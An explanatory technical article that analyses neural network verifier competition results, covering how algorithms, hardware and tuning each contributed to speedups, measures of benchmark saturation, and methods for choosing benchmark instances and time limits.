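The two β-CROWN rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the rule for choosing neurons. FSB needed fewer than half as many branches as BaBSR and nearly halved the average time. If every timeout counts as a full hour, as seems likely from the figures, timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds with FSB and 216 of the 226 with BaBSR. Each version averaged between 10 and 11 seconds on the properties it solved, so FSB's overall average was lower mainly because it solved three more of the 100 properties.

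By the same calculation, the LP-based verifier took about 28 minutes per solved property. It processed 0.43 branches per second, whereas β-CROWN processed about 2,250 with the same branching rule. Different computers account for some of this gap, because Wang and colleagues took the earlier verifiers' figures from those verifiers' own papers or from the 2020 competition.

Tighter bounds can matter more than examining more branches per second. A.set and BDD+ both ran on GPUs with the same branching rule. A.set examined about a sixteenth as many branches, but it timed out on 7% of the properties, compared with 20% for BDD+, because its bounds were tighter.

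Better algorithms help a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. On one CIFAR-10 network, CROWN alone proved 24.1% of the images robust, and β-CROWN reached 24.8%, the limit already established by attacks. On a small network for handwritten digits, CROWN proved 16.0% and β-CROWN 69.9%, with an upper limit of 84.2%.

The 2026 competition gives a rougher estimate of how much branching and its refinements add. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both compute linear bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, but SuperSimple stops after CROWN and α-CROWN. It solved 1,551 instances in the regular track, about half of the 3,164 that α,β-CROWN solved. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and α,β-CROWN also finds more counterexamples.

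Development has continued since β-CROWN. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers reported in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues that a new framework more than halved both problem size and total running time on problems that test whether a controller is stable.

### How much faster hardware explains

It is hard to separate how much of the speedup came from hardware and how much from algorithms, because GPUs became useful for verification only once methods existed that could run on them. The LP-based verifier in the table would have gained little from a GPU.

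The verifiers SDP-FO and β-CROWN both ran on GPUs, so comparing them holds the type of hardware roughly constant. SDP-FO uses a tighter relaxation that takes much more computation. On a network for handwritten digits, it took more than 20 hours per image and proved 43.4% of the images robust, while β-CROWN took 21.1 seconds on one GPU and proved 70.5%. The SDP-FO figures come from the SDP-FO paper, so the two GPUs may have been different models, but that is very unlikely to explain a factor of more than 3,000 in running time.

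ACAS Xu doesn't require a GPU. In 2026, the tool nnenum solved nearly every instance on the machine with 64 virtual CPUs. A day-long computation split perfectly across 64 processors would still take 22.5 minutes, more than eleven times the limit of 116 seconds. So unless a single processor had also become more than eleven times faster since 2017, an instance that took a day then would need a better algorithm to finish within the limit on that machine.

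New hardware explains even less of the change since 2024, because teams have had the same machines to choose from and only some teams, such as PyRAT's, switched machines.

### How much tuning explains

A verifier's many settings determine whether it splits inputs or neurons, how many cases it batches together, how long it searches for counterexamples and when it adds cuts. The competition lets teams choose these settings, and the benchmarks are public, so teams can tune them on the same kind of problems they will later be scored on.

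Some teams openly adapt their tools. NNV's developers say in the report by Ladner and colleagues that they tailor their approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a competition version, which it describes as "only for reproducing competition results", and a separate main version for everyone else. Having a separate version doesn't by itself prove that its settings account for many points, but the winning score does belong to a program that its developers don't recommend for ordinary use.

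Choosing good settings has become a research topic. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), a paper on training networks with provable robustness, cites *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN*, which Konstantin Kaulen and H. H. Hoos presented at the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. It also cites earlier work by König, Hoos and colleagues on speeding up verification through automatic configuration. This research suggests that default settings are not close to optimal in every case.

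NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no parameter tuning and works "out of the box" on the competition's benchmarks. In the 2026 regular track, it came fourth and solved 2,637 instances, 83% as many as α,β-CROWN. If the claim is right, a verifier can reach most of α,β-CROWN's total without separate settings for each benchmark.

The remaining 17% doesn't measure the effect of tuning, because the two tools also use different algorithms. NeuralSAT's developers have had years of competition benchmarks to work with, too. A team that chooses default settings because they perform well on those benchmarks has tuned its tool, even if users never have to change a parameter. A better way to measure the effect would be to run one verifier with both its general and its competition settings, on the public instances and on new ones. If the competition settings helped much more on the public instances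 than on the new ones, that would suggest over-tuning.

Adapting to each benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result. NNV did so and still came fifth in the regular track, with 1,149.5 points to NeuralSAT's 1,725.5.

### What Vibecheck adds

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed the newcomer Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck came second to α,β-CROWN in both tracks in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to 2,344.0 in the regular track and 574 to 600 in the extended track. Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for Vibecheck in the regular track, one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT.

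Vibecheck mostly combines known methods: bound propagation, slopes optimised in the style of α-CROWN, integer programming, and zonotopes and star sets, which are two other ways of enclosing a network's outputs. Its developers call only the GPU-based branch-and-bound solver "maybe new". Combining methods makes sense because verifiers often fail on different instances. A thesis chapter from Leiden University, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, found that the best verifiers mostly complement each other, rather than one dominating the rest. In the 2022 competition, for example, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other missed.

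Bak wrote about the development in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*. Vibe coding means telling an AI model what a program should do and letting the model write the code. Public benchmarks suit this way of working well because they provide thousands of problems in a standard format, and past results give a reference answer for many of them. A coding assistant can run the tool, find the instances that fail, change the code and try again, with little need for a person to judge each attempt.

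The result shows that two people with such an assistant can get close to the best verifier on public benchmarks within months. It is weaker evidence of how they would have done without those benchmarks or their experience. Bak has worked on verification for years, developed nnenum and co-proposed the cGAN benchmark, and he is one of the competition's organisers.

Second place also does not show how well Vibecheck handles unfamiliar problems. The new benchmarks give mixed evidence. Vibecheck's largest loss in the extended track came on isomorphic_acasxu, where the 12 instances it missed account for 24 of the 26 points by which it trailed α,β-CROWN. It lost almost no points on the track's other new benchmarks. The new benchmarks were also public before teams submitted their tools, so a good result could partly reflect tuning. Networks from an application that no benchmark covers would be a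 better test.

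## How to test whether a benchmark still tells verifiers apart

Anyone with a competition's result files can compute six measures that help to show whether a benchmark is saturated:

1. the best solved share, which is the largest share of instances that any single tool solves
2. the share of instances that at least one tool solves
3. the number of tools that solve every instance
4. the number of instances that some leading tools solve and others don't
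5. the solved share after 1, 10 and 60 seconds
6. the result of a simple baseline

Each of them can mislead when used alone. The 2026 regular track, with 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, has examples of each kind of mistake.

The table shows how many instances of each benchmark four of the tools solved, according to counts published by Ladner and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the smallest possible number of instances that separate the three highest-placed tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT). An instance separates them if at least one of the three solved it and at least one didn't.

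| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple | Tools at 100% | Separating instances (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| collins_rul_cnn | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| dist_shift | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| tllverifybench | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| sat_relu | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 65 | 4 | 11 |
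| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| cersyve | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 823 | 2 | 33 |
| relusplitter | 120 | 120 | 120 | 94 | 52 | 2 | 26 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 72 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 26 | 1 | 31 |
| malbeware | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 1 | 5 |
| vggnet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| metaroom | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
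| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 17 | 0 | 28 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 59 | 53 | 21 | 11 | 0 | 38 |
| cGAN | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| yolo | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| tinyimagenet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 35 | 0 | 68 |
| CORA | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 147 | 0 | 2 |
| cifar100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 33 | 0 | 41 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 22 |
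| vit | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 0 | 0, leaving out ACT | 53 |

### Solved shares

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (93.8%), Vibecheck 3,108 (92.1%) and SuperSimple 1,551 (46.0%). But safeNLP alone accounts for 1,080 of the instances, almost a third of the track. Without it, the three shares are 90.9%, 88.4% and 31.7%. Leaving it out even reverses the order of two tools. PyRAT solved 42 more instances than NeuralSAT on the whole track, but 42 fewer on the other 23 benchmarks.

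Averaging the share of instances solved on each of the 24 benchmarks also stops one benchmark from dominating. α,β-CROWN's average is 93.4%, close to its share of all instances, while SuperSimple's drops to 28.9%. A pooled total therefore makes the baseline look much better than it does on a typical benchmark.

α,β-CROWN solved 13 of the 24 benchmarks completely. On those 13, the best solved share is 100%, so no future tool can solve more. That says nothing about how the other tools did, however. On the same 13 benchmarks, PyRAT's solved share ranges from 10% to 100%.

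The share of instances that at least one tool solves shows what the field as a whole can do. Computing it exactly requires results for individual instances, but totals give a minimum. On tinyimagenet, for example, the most proofs by any tool was 139 and the most counterexamples was 39, so the tools together solved at least 178 instances. Adding these minimums across the whole track, excluding ACT's result on vit and SobolBox's unsound answers, gives 3,165, one more than α,β-CROWN solved alone. The true figure may be higher, because tools with similar totals may have solved different instances.

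This measure also counts every answer that the organisers credited, even doubtful ones. On cGAN, SobolBox received credit for nine unsound "holds" answers, and α,β-CROWN found 12 counterexamples. Together they cover all 21 instances, so cGAN would count as solved by the field. Including ACT's result on vit would add at least 77 more instances.

### Tools at 100% and separating instances

The number of tools that solve every instance of a benchmark shows how common a perfect result is. Nine tools did so on linearizenn, but only α,β-CROWN did on malbeware, nn4sys and vggnet16. This count is very sensitive to a single hard instance. No tool solved all of metaroom, yet α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each solved 99 of its 100 instances, with the same number of proofs and the same number of counterexamples. The count may also overstate agreement between independent methods when several tools share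 code or techniques.

Separating instances are the most direct evidence that a benchmark distinguishes particular tools. The table gives the minimum number of these instances, calculated by comparing proof counts and counterexample counts separately. On malbeware, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT completed 121, 121 and 118 proofs and found 29, 27 and 28 counterexamples. The proof counts differ by up to three and the counterexample counts by up to two, so at least five instances separate the tools. This assumes that the organisers didn't credit opposite answers on the same instance.

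By this arithmetic, at least 487 of the track's 3,373 instances (14.4%) separate the top three verifiers. Five benchmarks have none: ACAS Xu, collins_rul_cnn, dist_shift, linearizenn and tllverifybench. At least 58 instances (1.7%) separate α,β-CROWN from Vibecheck.

These minimums can be far below the true number of instances that separate two verifiers. On CORA, the two leaders each solved 152 instances and missed 28, so between 0 and 56 instances separate them, depending on how many of the missed instances they share. The organisers publish result files for every tool, so the exact number can be counted.

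A count of separating instances doesn't explain why one tool succeeds where another fails. Earlier work had linked performance only to coarse factors such as the network's architecture and number of inputs, so *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) proposes a "Difficulty Profile" that describes what makes an instance hard. Such a profile could help show whether a benchmark's separating instances all test the same weakness.

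### Running times and cactus plots

A cactus plot shows how many instances each tool solves as the time limit grows. Each curve plots one tool's solving times from shortest to longest, with the number of solved instances on the horizontal axis and time, often on a logarithmic scale, on the vertical axis. Tools that solve more instances have curves that extend further right, and faster tools have lower curves. The point where a curve crosses a horizontal line at ten seconds shows how many instances that tool solves within ten seconds. Some papers swap the two axes.

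The first 45 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 results show how much the time limit matters. All 45 properties hold. The table shows how many each tool proved within 1, 10, 60 and 116 seconds (the competition's limit).

| Tool | 1 s | 10 s | 60 s | 116 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| CORA | 0 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| ACT | 0 | 36 | 44 | 45 |
| nnenum | 1 | 30 | 43 | 45 |
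| NeuralSAT | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Bright | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 42 | 44 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For α,β-CROWN, a count covering 17 of the 45 gives times between 1.5 and 2.4 seconds.

With the full time limit, eight of the tools in the table tie at 45, including SobolBox, though its answers aren't proofs. A ten-second limit splits them into several groups, but the new order is partly misleading. NeuralSAT and Bright need at least 11 seconds for even the easiest of these proofs, yet both take less than a second on some violated ACAS Xu instances. They probably spend about the first ten seconds looking for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. If so, they score zero at ten seconds because of a setting that their developers could easily change.

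The curves of nnenum and NeuralSAT also cross, so which tool is better depends on the time limit. At ten seconds, nnenum leads 30 to 0, but at sixty seconds, NeuralSAT leads 45 to 43.

The speed ranking also depends on whether start-up time is counted. Excluding start-up, PyRAT proved 42 of the 45 within two seconds, and Vibecheck proved none that quickly. Start-up takes PyRAT about 7.5 seconds and Vibecheck about 1.7, and with it included, Vibecheck would be faster on all 45. Start-up time matters to users who launch the tool separately for each property, but it is negligible for those who check thousands of properties in one run.

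The cactus plot in *PEREGRiNN* (2020) compares five verifiers on 300 robustness problems, with one processor core each. Neurify proved far more cases than the others at very short time limits but never proved more than 150 in total, so a plot cut off after the first few seconds would have made it look like the clear winner. PEREGRiNN's developers concluded that their tool had a worse best case than Neurify and nnenum but performed much more consistently across the test cases.

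Each tool's times are sorted separately, so the tenth point on one curve usually represents a different instance from the tenth point on another. Two tools that solve opposite halves of a benchmark can therefore have identical curves. The curves also include no penalty for wrong answers. A scatter plot avoids the first problem because each point shows both tools' times on the same instance.

### SuperSimple as a baseline

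Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy. In his view, a benchmark is largely solved if an attack followed by bound propagation, without any splitting, solves almost all of its instances. He also wanted to show how much modest hardware and simple methods can solve, and to find cases where advanced verifiers do unnecessary work.

By that standard, malbeware is the only clear case, with SuperSimple at 99.3%. The next highest are dist_shift (84.7%), CORA (81.7%) and safeNLP (76.2%).

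Splitting the baseline's result into proofs and counterexamples shows which parts of a benchmark still tell verifiers apart. On safeNLP, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, but completed only 161 of its 418 proofs. The instances with counterexamples, more than 60% of the benchmark, therefore don't distinguish the winner from the baseline, but the remaining instances do so quite well.

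A baseline verifier can score low for reasons other than a benchmark's difficulty. SuperSimple completed no proofs on cifar100 or tinyimagenet, partly because the benchmarks' proposers had removed images that CROWN alone could verify.

SuperSimple solved no instances on eight benchmarks, and some of those zeros look like technical failures. On collins_rul_cnn, for example, seven tools solved all 62 instances, and even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found all 17 counterexamples. SuperSimple's gradient-based search would probably have found at least one of them if it had run properly. One should check the logs for crashes and unsupported operations before treating a zero as evidence of difficulty.

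### What all six measures take for granted

The six measures count credited answers, and some of those may be wrong. No tool received credit for a counterexample on nn4sys, vggnet16, vit or yolo. Under the competition's rules, a program that always answered "holds" without analyzing the network would have scored 100 on all four. On linearizenn, where only one of the 60 properties is violated, it would have earned 590 points for its correct answers and lost 150 for the wrong one, leaving 440 points and a score of 73.

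Even the best verifiers sometimes give false "holds" answers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, which reported properties as verified despite hidden counterexamples. A high solved share should therefore carry less weight on a benchmark without known answers than on one with them.

### Five benchmarks compared

linearizenn concerns an aircraft-taxiing controller. Nine of the twelve tools with results solved all 60 instances, so it cannot rank the established verifiers. SuperSimple solved only 15, which on its own would suggest a demanding benchmark. Both results make sense together. The networks have four inputs, so a verifier that splits the input ranges can handle them, while one that never splits usually can't. The benchmark can still show whether a new tool's splitting works, as with n2v, which solved 54.

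LSNC-ReLU has the same best solved share as linearizenn, 100%, but a very different spread of results across tools. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while the next tool, NNV, solved 9. Neither NNV nor PyRAT completed any proofs. Dropping the benchmark because its best share is 100% would remove one of the strongest separators of the two leaders from the other tools, though it doesn't separate the leaders from each other. The average time limit is only about 27 seconds, so a longer one might narrow the gap between the leaders and the rest.

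On CORA, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, 152 of 180, but the SuperSimple baseline solved 147. The extra techniques in α,β-CROWN therefore gained a net five of the 33 instances that SuperSimple left unsolved, compared with 127 of 167 on cifar100. CORA still has room for improvement, but it hardly distinguishes today's best tools. It may become useful again if someone develops a method that solves the remaining 28 instances quickly.

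malbeware, a benchmark of malware classifiers, is the opposite of LSNC-ReLU. Only α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances, which makes it look selective if one counts tools at 100%. But SuperSimple, NeuralSAT and Bright each solved 149, and the baseline finished ahead of Vibecheck (148) and PyRAT (146). Differences this small may depend on how long a tool searches for counterexamples or on how it uses the time limit. They are poor evidence that one verifier is more capable than another. On nn4sys, which also has just one tool at 100%, Vibecheck missed 10 instances and SuperSimple missed 168, so the same count goes with much larger differences.

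ACAS Xu is saturated only for the three tools that tie at 186 solved instances. SuperSimple solved 92 (54 proofs and 38 counterexamples), so the benchmark still shows the value of splitting. Running times could rank the three leaders if the organisers first decide whether to include start-up time.

### Tools that complement one another

Running two verifiers helps when they solve different instances. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) measured this benefit for an earlier generation of verifiers in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They ran eight verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per network and a one-hour limit per instance. Their main analysis used ε = 0.012.

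The benchmark for ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits had 2,500 instances. Of these, 2,308 were solved by at least one of the three GPU-based verifiers, and 948 by all three. Only one or two verifiers solved each of the remaining 1,360, so more than half of the benchmark separated the tools. The best tool, β-CROWN, solved 2,247.

König and colleagues used two measures of how much a verifier adds to a group. Let *s*(*V*) be the number of instances that at least one verifier in the set *V* solves. The marginal contribution of verifier *v* is the number of instances the group loses without it:

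MC(*v*) = *s*(*V*) − *s*(*V* without *v*)

Marginal contribution undervalues tools that solve the same instances. On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each have a marginal contribution of zero, because the other solves all 80 instances. But if both were removed, the remaining tools would solve at most 12, because they proved none of the 68 properties that hold.

A verifier's marginal contribution gives it no credit for instances that other verifiers also solve, and the Shapley value corrects for this. It is the average number of new instances a verifier adds when the verifiers join a group one at a time, taken over all possible joining orders. If tools A and B solve the same eight instances and tool C solves two others, A adds eight when it joins before B and nothing when it joins after, so its Shapley value is 4. B's is also 4 and C's is 2, and the three values add up to the ten instances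 that the group solves. Their marginal contributions are 0, 0 and 2, which would make C look like the only useful tool.

The handwritten-digit results show the same pattern. The contributions in the table are each tool's fraction of the total for all three.

| Verifier | Solved, of 2,500 | Share of marginal contributions | Share of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
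| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

β-CROWN solved the most instances but almost none that the other two both missed. A ranking by marginal contribution alone would put the strongest tool last.

Combining tools brought a smaller practical gain than you might expect from these shares. König and colleagues calculated that if the CPU-based verifiers VeriNet and nnenum each got half the time, together they would solve 1,817 of the handwritten-digit instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On colour images, VeriNet and Neurify together would solve 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

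Some of the differences also came from compatibility problems. β-CROWN failed on 253 handwritten-digit instances, 251 of them because of miscellaneous errors, a category that includes unsupported network structures. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures were also miscellaneous errors. These instances separate the tools but are weak evidence of which verification method is stronger. For someone choosing a tool to use without modification, the case König and colleagues had in mind, such failures matter as much as timeouts.

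The study covers tools published between 2018 and 2022, so its rankings are out of date, but its measures would work just as well on the 2026 result files.

### How saturation affects the ranking

α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points in the 2026 regular track. The two tools got the same score on 13 benchmarks, so those contributed nothing to the gap. These aren't the same 13 that α,β-CROWN solved completely. They include cGAN, CORA and metaroom, where both leaders left the same number of instances unsolved, but not malbeware, nn4sys or vggnet16, where only α,β-CROWN solved everything.

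The whole gap therefore comes from the other eleven benchmarks. The differences in the table are calculated from the tools' published points on each benchmark, and they add up to 65.3 rather than 65.4 because of rounding.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN's lead in points | Difference in solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 38.9 | 14 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 13.2 | 5 |
| vggnet16 | 11.1 | 2 |
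| vit | 6.0 | 12 |
| nn4sys | 5.2 | 10 |
| yolo | 3.0 | 2 |
| ml4acopf | 2.9 | 2 |
| malbeware | 1.3 | 2 |
| cifar100 | 1.3 | 2 |
| tinyimagenet | −0.6 | −1 |
| SoundnessBench | −17.0 | 6 |

The traffic signs benchmark accounts for about 60% of the gap between α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, because α,β-CROWN found 14 more counterexamples there. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN would still win by 26.4 points, but much of its current margin comes from finding counterexamples in three binarised networks, which is a fairly specialised skill.

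Each instance also counts for more in a smaller benchmark. Two instances are worth 11.1 points on vggnet16, which has 18 instances, but 1.3 points on malbeware, which has 150.

A single wrong answer can matter more than any of these except the traffic signs. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved six more instances than Vibecheck but got one wrong. If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" on that instance, it would have scored 100 on the benchmark to Vibecheck's 89.8, and α,β-CROWN's overall lead would have grown to 92.5 points.

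A benchmark that is saturated for the leading verifiers can still decide a lower place. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved safeNLP completely, so it did not affect the contest for first place. NeuralSAT, however, gave 86 wrong answers and scored zero on the benchmark. If it had answered "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and 1,814.7 overall, passing PyRAT's 1,813.6 for third place.

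The scoring method can also change the ranking. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues scored the results under an alternative scheme, which swapped NNV and nnenum, officially fifth and sixth.

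## How to choose instances and time limits

In their review of the first three competitions, Brix and colleagues wanted benchmarks that were "not so easy that every tool can solve all of them". Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) quote that aim in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* and point out that verification problems can be very easy whatever their size. Many proposers therefore collect more instances than they need, run existing programs on them and use the results to choose which to keep.

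The table compares five benchmarks whose proposers did this.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Instances the proposers removed | Left | Known to be violated | Best result by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vit | CIFAR-10 test images | Those that PGD falsified or a CROWN-like method proved | 200 | 0 | 123, leaving out ACT |
| cifar100 | CIFAR-100 test images | Those that CROWN proved | 200 | about 36 | 160 |
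| MNIST_GDVB | 608 | Those that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB solved within 200 s | 90 | 0 | 48 |
| CIFAR_GDVB | 42 networks, 39 properties | Those that the same two tools solved within 20 s | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60,000 | None, but α,β-CROWN's running times guided the sampling | 60 | 12 | 38 |

### Removing what a simple attack falsifies

The filter that takes the least compute is an adversarial attack, in which the proposer runs PGD on every candidate instance and drops those for which it finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues report that for vit, the α,β-CROWN team used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, or up to 100,000 steps per image.

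SuperSimple's basic attack finds counterexamples for 126 of the 180 instances in the CORA benchmark, so 70% of the benchmark mainly tests whether a tool includes a working attack.

A proposer can also adjust the property instead of dropping the instance. In ml4acopf, which concerns power grids, the proposers chose the size of the perturbation and the permitted violation so that plain PGD found no counterexample. Some of the properties were still false, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each found six counterexamples, while SuperSimple found none. An attack filter therefore doesn't guarantee that the remaining properties hold, and the counterexamples it misses are harder to find.

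Without such checks, the mix of true and false properties is hard to control. For the traffic-sign benchmark, the proposers drew three images for each of three networks and applied five perturbation sizes, from 1 to 15. These choices produced the 45 instances on which no tool has proved anything. In tllverifybench, a random procedure picks a threshold for the network's output and the direction of the inequality. Its proposer, James Ferlez, says this favours properties with counterexamples, but only 12 of the 32 instances in the 2026 edition had one.

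### Why some violated instances should stay

Removing every violated instance also removes the competition's only check on false "holds" answers, so a program that always answered "holds" would get full marks on vit. On cifar100, where tools found 33 counterexamples, the same program would lose 4,950 points on those instances and earn 1,670 on the other 167, for a total of −3,280.

One wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so the program's total score is negative once tools find counterexamples for more than a sixteenth of the instances. A benchmark of 200 instances therefore needs at least 13 violated ones, and cifar100 has roughly 36, which is more than enough.

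Subtler bugs in a verifier are harder to catch. Most tools run an attack before they compute bounds, so they correctly answer "violated" on instances with easy counterexamples even if their bounds are faulty. To expose such a bug, a benchmark needs counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss, and a proposer has to plant those deliberately.

In the 2026 vit results, ACT received credit for "holds" on all 200 instances, while the next-best tool received it for 123. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether ACT's answers are right, and we can't tell from the scores.

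Other evidence about ACT's correctness is mixed. ACT's developers say that their tool compares its computed bounds with sampled runs of the network to detect unsound results. But ACT received seven penalties on dist_shift, all on instances with violated properties. The totals don't show whether it wrongly answered "holds" or submitted invalid counterexamples. Either way, the errors were detected because 8 of dist_shift's 72 properties were violated. Neither the developers' check nor the penalties show whether ACT's answers on vit are correct, but a few violated instances in vit would have provided some direct evidence.

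The uncertainty affects the other tools too, because every score is relative to the best result. With ACT's 200 as the maximum, α,β-CROWN scored 61.5 on vit and Vibecheck scored 55.5. Without ACT, they would have scored 100 and 90.2. No tool's overall rank would have changed in 2026, but ranks could change in a closer contest.

### Removing what plain bound propagation proves

An instance can also be too easy because its property is simple to prove. For cifar100, the α,β-CROWN team ran plain CROWN on the candidate images and removed those it proved robust. The networks were trained using CROWN, which probably made many images easy for this method. The team filtered tinyimagenet in a similar way.

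The remaining properties separate the tools well. On cifar100, α,β-CROWN completed 127 proofs, NeuralSAT 104, PyRAT 88 and ACT 35. But on malbeware, removing every instance that SuperSimple solves would have left only one.

Because this filter removes the easiest proofs, the 80% that α,β-CROWN solved on cifar100 is not the share of ordinary test images that it can handle. If CROWN alone had proved half of the original candidates, for example, a verifier that solved 80% of the rest would have solved 90% of all the candidates.

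### Removing what strong tools solve quickly

A stricter filter uses complete verifiers. Duong and colleagues combined this filter with GDVB, a program that generates benchmarks from a single seed network. GDVB systematically varies features such as the number of layers and neurons per layer, so that the networks cover many combinations.

Duong and colleagues started with a seed network for handwritten digits that had three layers of 1,024 neurons each. From it, GDVB generated 38 networks, along with 16 robustness properties that differed in the image and the size of the perturbation. Pairing every network with every property gave 608 instances. They then ran α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, the top two tools of the 2022 competition, for up to 200 seconds per instance and removed every instance that either solved. The remaining 90 instances make up the MNIST_GDVB benchmark.

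With 900 seconds per instance, the tools solved 51 of the 90 between them. VeriStable, a verifier that Duong and colleagues developed from NeuralSAT, solved 48, α,β-CROWN 40, MN-BaB 20 and the original NeuralSAT 4. On ACAS Xu, VeriStable solved 186 instances and NeuralSAT 184, so the easier benchmark showed almost no difference between the two.

MNIST_GDVB also showed which of VeriStable's techniques mattered. Searching several cases in parallel raised the number of solved instances from 4 to 14. Detecting neurons that become stable during the search raised it to 38. Restarting the search in a different order, while keeping what the tool had already learned, raised it to 48.

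Duong and colleagues left out the 39 instances that no tool solved, so VeriStable solved 94% of the instances in the experiment but 53% of the full benchmark. A future verifier could show the most progress on those 39. GDVB's systematic coverage applies to the original 608 instances. The filter removed 85% of them, and not at random, so the remaining instances may cover the combinations unevenly, although Duong and colleagues say they still have significant architectural diversity.

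The cutoff for removing easy instances matters too. NeuralSAT's developers built CIFAR_GDVB in the same way, from a small network for colour images, but removed only instances that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved within 20 seconds. In the benchmark's first experiment, which allowed half an hour per instance, α,β-CROWN solved all 60 that remained, NeuralSAT 58 and MN-BaB 47. Although fully solved, the benchmark was still useful for studying NeuralSAT, which solved only 38 instances with restarts turned off.

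### Sampling by measured running time

A proposer can control how many easy instances to include instead of removing them. Konstantin Kaulen did this for Challenging Certified Training, a new benchmark in 2026. Its six networks are image classifiers he trained with MTL-IBP, a method designed to make robustness provable. He ran the verifier α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties.

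Ladner and colleagues list the results for each network. Standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved the classification robust.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
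| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

The first two rows show why timeouts matter. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but 14.33% of its properties timed out. If all of those images were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%. The same calculation gives at most 72.62% for the narrower network. Nobody can say which network is more robust until a verifier settles more of these cases.

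Kaulen sorted the properties into four bands by running time and drew ten instances per network:

| α,β-CROWN's running time | Instances per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout at 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |

A random sample of 60 would have contained about three timeouts instead of 18. However, the method takes a lot of computation, and the timeouts alone add up to 832 hours, or nearly 35 days on a single machine.

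In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances (63%) and Vibecheck solved 33. Counting the individual results gives 21 instances that no tool solved. Kaulen deliberately included 42 instances among the 60 that α,β-CROWN had solved during the selection, so its 63% largely reflects the mix of instances. On the full set of 60,000, α,β-CROWN had solved 95%.

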